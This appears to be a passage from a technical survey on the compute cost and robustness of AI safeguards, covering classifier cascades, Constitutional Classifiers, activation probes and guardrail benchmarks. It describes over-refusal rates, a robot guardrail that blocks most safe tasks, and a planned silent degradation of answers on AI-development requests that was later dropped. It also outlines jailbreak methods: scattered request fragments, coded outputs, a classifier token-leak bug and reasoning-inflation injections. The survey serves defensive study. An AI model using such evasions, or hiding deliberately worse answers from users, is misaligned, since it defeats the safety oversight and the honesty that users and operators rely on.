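Replacing $g$'s probabilities with a single label makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, and the GELU step can also flatten gradients. To avoid both problems, Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack's gradient attacks on a smoother substitute that used $g$'s original probabilities and took 90% of $h$'s contribution from its untransformed logits. They then tested the resulting images on the real mixture.

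Bypassing the transformation lowered the CIFAR-100 mixture's apparent robust accuracy from 42.97%, slightly more than its robust model's, to 41.80%. Without the bypass, the gradient-free Square attack fooled the mixture on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With it, Square found no additional images. A second adaptive attack, which calculated its loss on the real mixture and its gradients on the substitute, was slightly weaker, leaving 41.91% robust accuracy.

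To test adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues added an attack to AutoAttack that tries to lower $\alpha$. In the smaller tests, it reduced robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points, from 42.78% to 42.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.94% to 32.80% on CIFAR-100. However, the mixing network had trained on similar attacks, and the PGD-trained versions show how much accuracy a mixture can lose against attacks unlike those it trained on.

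The people who designed the mixtures also designed these attacks, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break the mixtures would be. Bai and colleagues do report one outside test, by OODRobustBench, a benchmark that includes kinds of attack not used in training. They say the mixture was more accurate on clean images and more robust to these unfamiliar attacks than its robust base model.

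Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023) also start with an accurate model and a robust one, but they use both as teachers to train a single new network. Bai and colleagues note that this training takes a long time. The operator then runs only one model per query, but has to check a completely new network for negative flips.

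## Cascades and classifiers around language models

MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing run two models on every query. A cascade reduces this overhead by running a lightweight check on every input and a more compute-intensive check only on the inputs the first one flags. Companies that serve large language models use cascades for safety classifiers, which stop conversations that look harmful.

If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per input, the costly one costs $c_2$, and the first stage escalates a share $q$ of inputs to the second, the expected cost per input is

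$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Suppose the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of inputs. With $c_2 = 1$, the cascade uses 0.43, less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute, so halving $c_1$ would save 0.17, while halving $q$ would save only 0.05.

The cascade saves computation only while $q$ is below $1 - c_1/c_2$, which is two thirds in this example. If an attacker forces every input to escalate, computation triples to a third more than running the second stage alone. If the attacker sends only a tenth of the traffic and all of those inputs escalate, $q$ rises to 0.19 and computation increases by 21%.

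A simple cascade blocks an input only if both stages flag it. The first stage can flag many harmless inputs without causing many refusals, since the second stage clears most of them. But an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, so the cascade can't catch more attacks than its first stage does. The operator therefore has to set the first threshold low and accept a larger $q$.

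### Early exits and slowdown attacks

An early-exit network applies the same idea inside one model. It has small classifiers attached to several intermediate layers, and it stops at the first one that is confident enough. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, combined early exits with adversarial training. The extra classifiers added less than 2% to the computation of a full pass. The table compares ordinary adversarially trained networks with their early-exit versions:

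| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Million operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 83.62% → 83.79% | 42.29% → 43.32% | 79.4 → 57.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 84.42% → 84.91% | 46.92% → 46.99% | 86.9 → 60.8 |
| Small network, MNIST | 99.49% → 99.52% | 96.31% → 96.43% | 9.3 → 6.1 |

With adversarial training, early exits cut computation by 27% to 34% with no loss of accuracy or robustness. Without it, they saved 63% on ResNet-38, so adversarial training removed more than half of the possible saving. Robust networks seem to need more layers before their predictions are confident enough to exit early.

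Training has to include attacks on every exit. When Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-38 only on attacks against the final exit, it had 42.74% accuracy under those attacks but 5.58% under an attack on one of the early exits. For the networks in the table, they computed one attack per exit for each image and trained on the one that most increased the average loss across all exits. ResNet-38 has seven exits, so this multiplies the one-off computation for training.

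The robust accuracies come mainly from 20-step PGD. Hu and colleagues ran several versions of the attack on the whole test set and reported the lowest accuracy. An attacker who picked the most effective version for each image would do at least as well, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

Early exits also let an attacker try to slow the model down instead of causing a wrong answer. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, perturbed images in ways that kept confidence low at the early exits. This removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. In a deployment that splits the network between a small device and the cloud, it made responses 1.5 to 5 times slower. Standard attacks did not slow the network and in many cases made it stop earlier, so an operator who tested only accuracy under attack would miss the problem. Adversarial training gave limited protection.

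A slowdown attack on an early-exit network can at worst force a full pass. An attack on a reasoning model can add much more computation because the model can keep writing until it reaches a token limit. *OverThink* (2025) describes attacks that plant text in the untrusted material an application gives such a model to read. The planted text makes the model reason far longer but leaves its answer unchanged, so users have little reason to notice. On one question-answering benchmark, the attacks increased reasoning tokens by up to 46 times, and common filters were largely ineffective. A strict token limit would contain the extra computation, but it would also cut short the reasoning on difficult legitimate questions.

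### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published the most detailed measurements of a classifier system in production. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the language model's response as the model writes it.

The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

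The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and restricted content. For example, listing common medications is permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. Developers turn the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each category.
2. Automated tools translate and rephrase these texts and apply known jailbreak styles to them.
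3. A language model invents further attacks to add to the training data.
4. The developers fine-tune language models on the result, together with a large pool of harmless conversations.

To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and generate new data.

After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore read the text as it appears, whereas they would have to wait for the full response if the guardrail checked only finished responses.

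Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made it answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none showed it answering more than five in full detail. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless or got very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria.

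One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak relied on a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. The software that connects a classifier to the model therefore needs testing too.

The prototype was unusable in practice because its classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic. They were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a constitution covering only chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The researchers estimated that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, assuming an efficient implementation.

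Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the practical system and less than 5% of the time with it. The human red-teamers never attacked this system, so the 2025 results show strong resistance to human attackers in one system and acceptable overhead and fidelity in another. When the developers applied the improved methods to the broader weapons domain, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the practical system's low refusal rate came partly from its narrower constitution.

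### Reading the prompt and response together

Later red-teaming found two weaknesses in the two-classifier design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, so the input classifier receives only harmless pieces. Others make the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier receives without the prompt that explains it.

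These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This loss of capability limits the harm the attacks can do, but the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find others that reduce capability less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, a single model that evaluates the response in the context of the prompt as the response is generated. It uses about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now processes the responses.

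To reduce this compute, the team built a cascade with the same proportions as the example at the start of this section. The first stage is about a third the size of the second and escalates roughly 10% of traffic to it. The cascade, newer models and other optimisations together cut compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. The updated second-stage model alone accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 that the formula gives for these rounded inputs.

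According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first detects a topic, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is hard to evade if the subject is obvious, but it escalates every legitimate question on that subject, so it would save little computation on a service for biologists.

### Probes on the model's own activations

Even a small first-stage classifier has to read the whole conversation again. A linear probe avoids this by reusing activations that the protected model has already computed. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

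$$p_t = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that is $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096$, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But only someone who runs the protected model can read its activations, and a probe trained on one model's activations usually won't work on another's.

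Training is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the estimate for the shared text towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each token by

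$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

With $\tau = 1$, tokens that score −4 and 2 get weights of about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly. This suits the system because one alarm is enough to stop a response.

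On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. If two scores have errors with equal variance and correlation $r$, averaging them multiplies the error variance by $(1+r)/2$. This reduces the variance by 5% when $r = 0.9$ and by 25% when $r = 0.5$. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This is probably because the probe uses the protected model's internal processing, while both separate classifiers work from the text.

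This test used a fixed set of old attacks. Ensembles of image classifiers also looked much stronger until attackers searched for inputs that fooled every member at once. The more relevant evidence therefore comes from people attacking the complete system.

In that system, a probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score is $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$, so the probe still affects the decision on escalated exchanges. With $c_1$ close to zero and $q = 0.055$, the formula gives a computational cost of 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

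Because the first stage uses almost no compute, a slowdown attack that forced every exchange to escalate would increase the system's compute use about 18-fold, but only to the level of running the second stage on every exchange.

### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table adds 95% Poisson intervals, which show how much the rates could differ by chance:

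| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities and attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, two classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

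The cost column is relative to Anthropic's last-generation system, so 3.5% doesn't mean that safeguards add 3.5% to the compute needed to run the model. If the last generation added about 23.7%, as the 2025 system did, the new one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers and the protected models have changed since then.

The evidence that the probe system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it uses less computation. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest, but the interval around that rate includes the last-generation system's rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably to the probe system about 15% of the time.

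The evidence for reading prompts and responses together is stronger. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the last-generation rate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in their favour about one time in twenty.

The conditions also changed between tests. The last-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the newest protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement could come from the models' own refusals, although Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is small. For the two cascades, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers practice questions with grading criteria, which probably helped the attackers. They also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones, so red-teamers may have reported fewer of the narrower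 ones.

The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort. Ten careful prompts from a skilled person may reveal more than thousands from a script. Participants in the programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. None found a jailbreak that made the system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

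The developer ran all these comparisons. Results were less favourable outside the bounty programme, where expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper also credits the UK and US governments' AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI with red-teaming versions of the system, but it doesn't report their results separately.

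The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation system refused in its first week of production. They compare the 0.05% with 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The probe system refuses more than the two systems before it.

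A rate of 0.05% means one refusal in every 2,000 queries. Some of these are correct refusals of harmful requests, so the share of negative flips is lower. That share is probably higher among chemists and biologists, because the 2025 system's false positives were more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A system can also pass a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and requests that trigger these safeguards go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

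A false alarm harms fidelity less when the flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. The user still gets an answer, and the false alarm causes a negative flip only if Opus 4.8 fails where Fable 5 would have succeeded. The operator can therefore tolerate more false alarms than with refusals. But it has to keep a second model running, although a company that already serves Opus 4.8 may need little extra capacity.

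Anthropic seems to have used this freedom to set stricter thresholds. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company said fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the fallback. That limit is 100 times the January system's refusal rate, but the two can't be compared directly because a session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 safeguards cover more subjects.

Users soon found false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback soon after release, but no longer did when the article appeared. An immunologist also reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards. These anecdotes don't establish how often false alarms occurred, but they show that basic science questions were affected.

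Anthropic originally planned an exception for requests that appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. Fable 5 would give worse answers to these requests without telling the user. After researchers objected, the company switched to a visible fallback. Silent degradation is a particular problem for fidelity because customers can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake, which makes negative flips much harder to find and report.

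Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude as a monitor that requires little compute. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, after each response Claude writes a short safety assessment that users don't see. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a more compute-intensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%.

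A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for blocking conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 78% of those and 1% of the rest, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. The assessments only select conversations for later review, so most users would never notice a false alarm.

### Other guardrails compared

Anthropic's systems are closed, so other researchers can't easily compare them with alternatives under equal conditions. In a 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues compared downloadable guardrails under equal conditions. The table shows some of their results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the protected model. The first two columns of figures are averages over nine attacks. X-Teaming is an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it over many turns.

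| Guardrail and what it checks | Attack success rate | Pass guardrail rate | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | 91% |
| Llama Guard, prompts | 22.7% | 70.4% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 22.5% | 22.5% | 96% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.3% | 35.2% | 96% |
| WildGuard, responses | 15.8% | 15.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner, prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, responses | 14.1% | 14.1% | 95% |
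| GradientCuff, the model's gradients | 14.8% | 26.9% | 64% |

Far fewer attacks got past each guardrail when it checked responses instead of prompts, but the attacks' final success rates were almost the same because the protected model refused many of the prompts that the guardrails missed. Checking responses should help more when the protected model refuses less reliably.

The guardrails that checked responses were slower than the versions that checked prompts, because they waited for the model to finish. Anthropic's streaming classifiers avoid most of this delay.

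Almost none of the guardrails helped against X-Teaming, even those that could see the whole conversation. The success rates above 91% don't show that a guardrail made the model more vulnerable, because X-Teaming produces different prompts in each run and each rate comes from only about 100 harmful goals.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. It used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which it altered with five jailbreak methods. Some guardrails checked the user's instruction, some the robot's plan, and others each action just before the robot carried it out.

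| Guardrail and what it checks | Unsafe requests passed | Harm occurred | Safe requests blocked | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 1.0× |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | About 1× |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | About 1× |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | About 1× |
| AgentSpec, each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03× |
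| RoboSafe, each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45× |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it barely distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, intervening on 93% of the former and 91% of the latter. With RoboSafe, the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

Llama Guard was much more selective when it checked the instruction than when it checked the robot's plan. Checking the instruction blocked 60% of unsafe requests and only 2.7% of safe ones, while checking the plan blocked slightly fewer unsafe requests and eight times as many safe ones. Blocking an unsafe instruction before planning began also saved nearly all the time the robot would have spent on the task.

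Giving the guardrails the robot's camera image didn't improve their defence. When Llama Guard checked plans with the image, it blocked fewer safe requests (11.7%, down from 21.7%) but let through more unsafe ones (66.1%, up from 44.4%). The image made the guardrail more lenient, much as a higher threshold would. The researchers suggest that ordinary household objects dominate the image and dilute the evidence of danger in the text.

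The attacks in this study targeted the model that plans the robot's actions. RoboPAIR, for example, revised each prompt over ten rounds based on that model's responses, without trying to evade a particular guardrail. An attack adapted to the guardrails would probably get more unsafe requests past them than the table shows.
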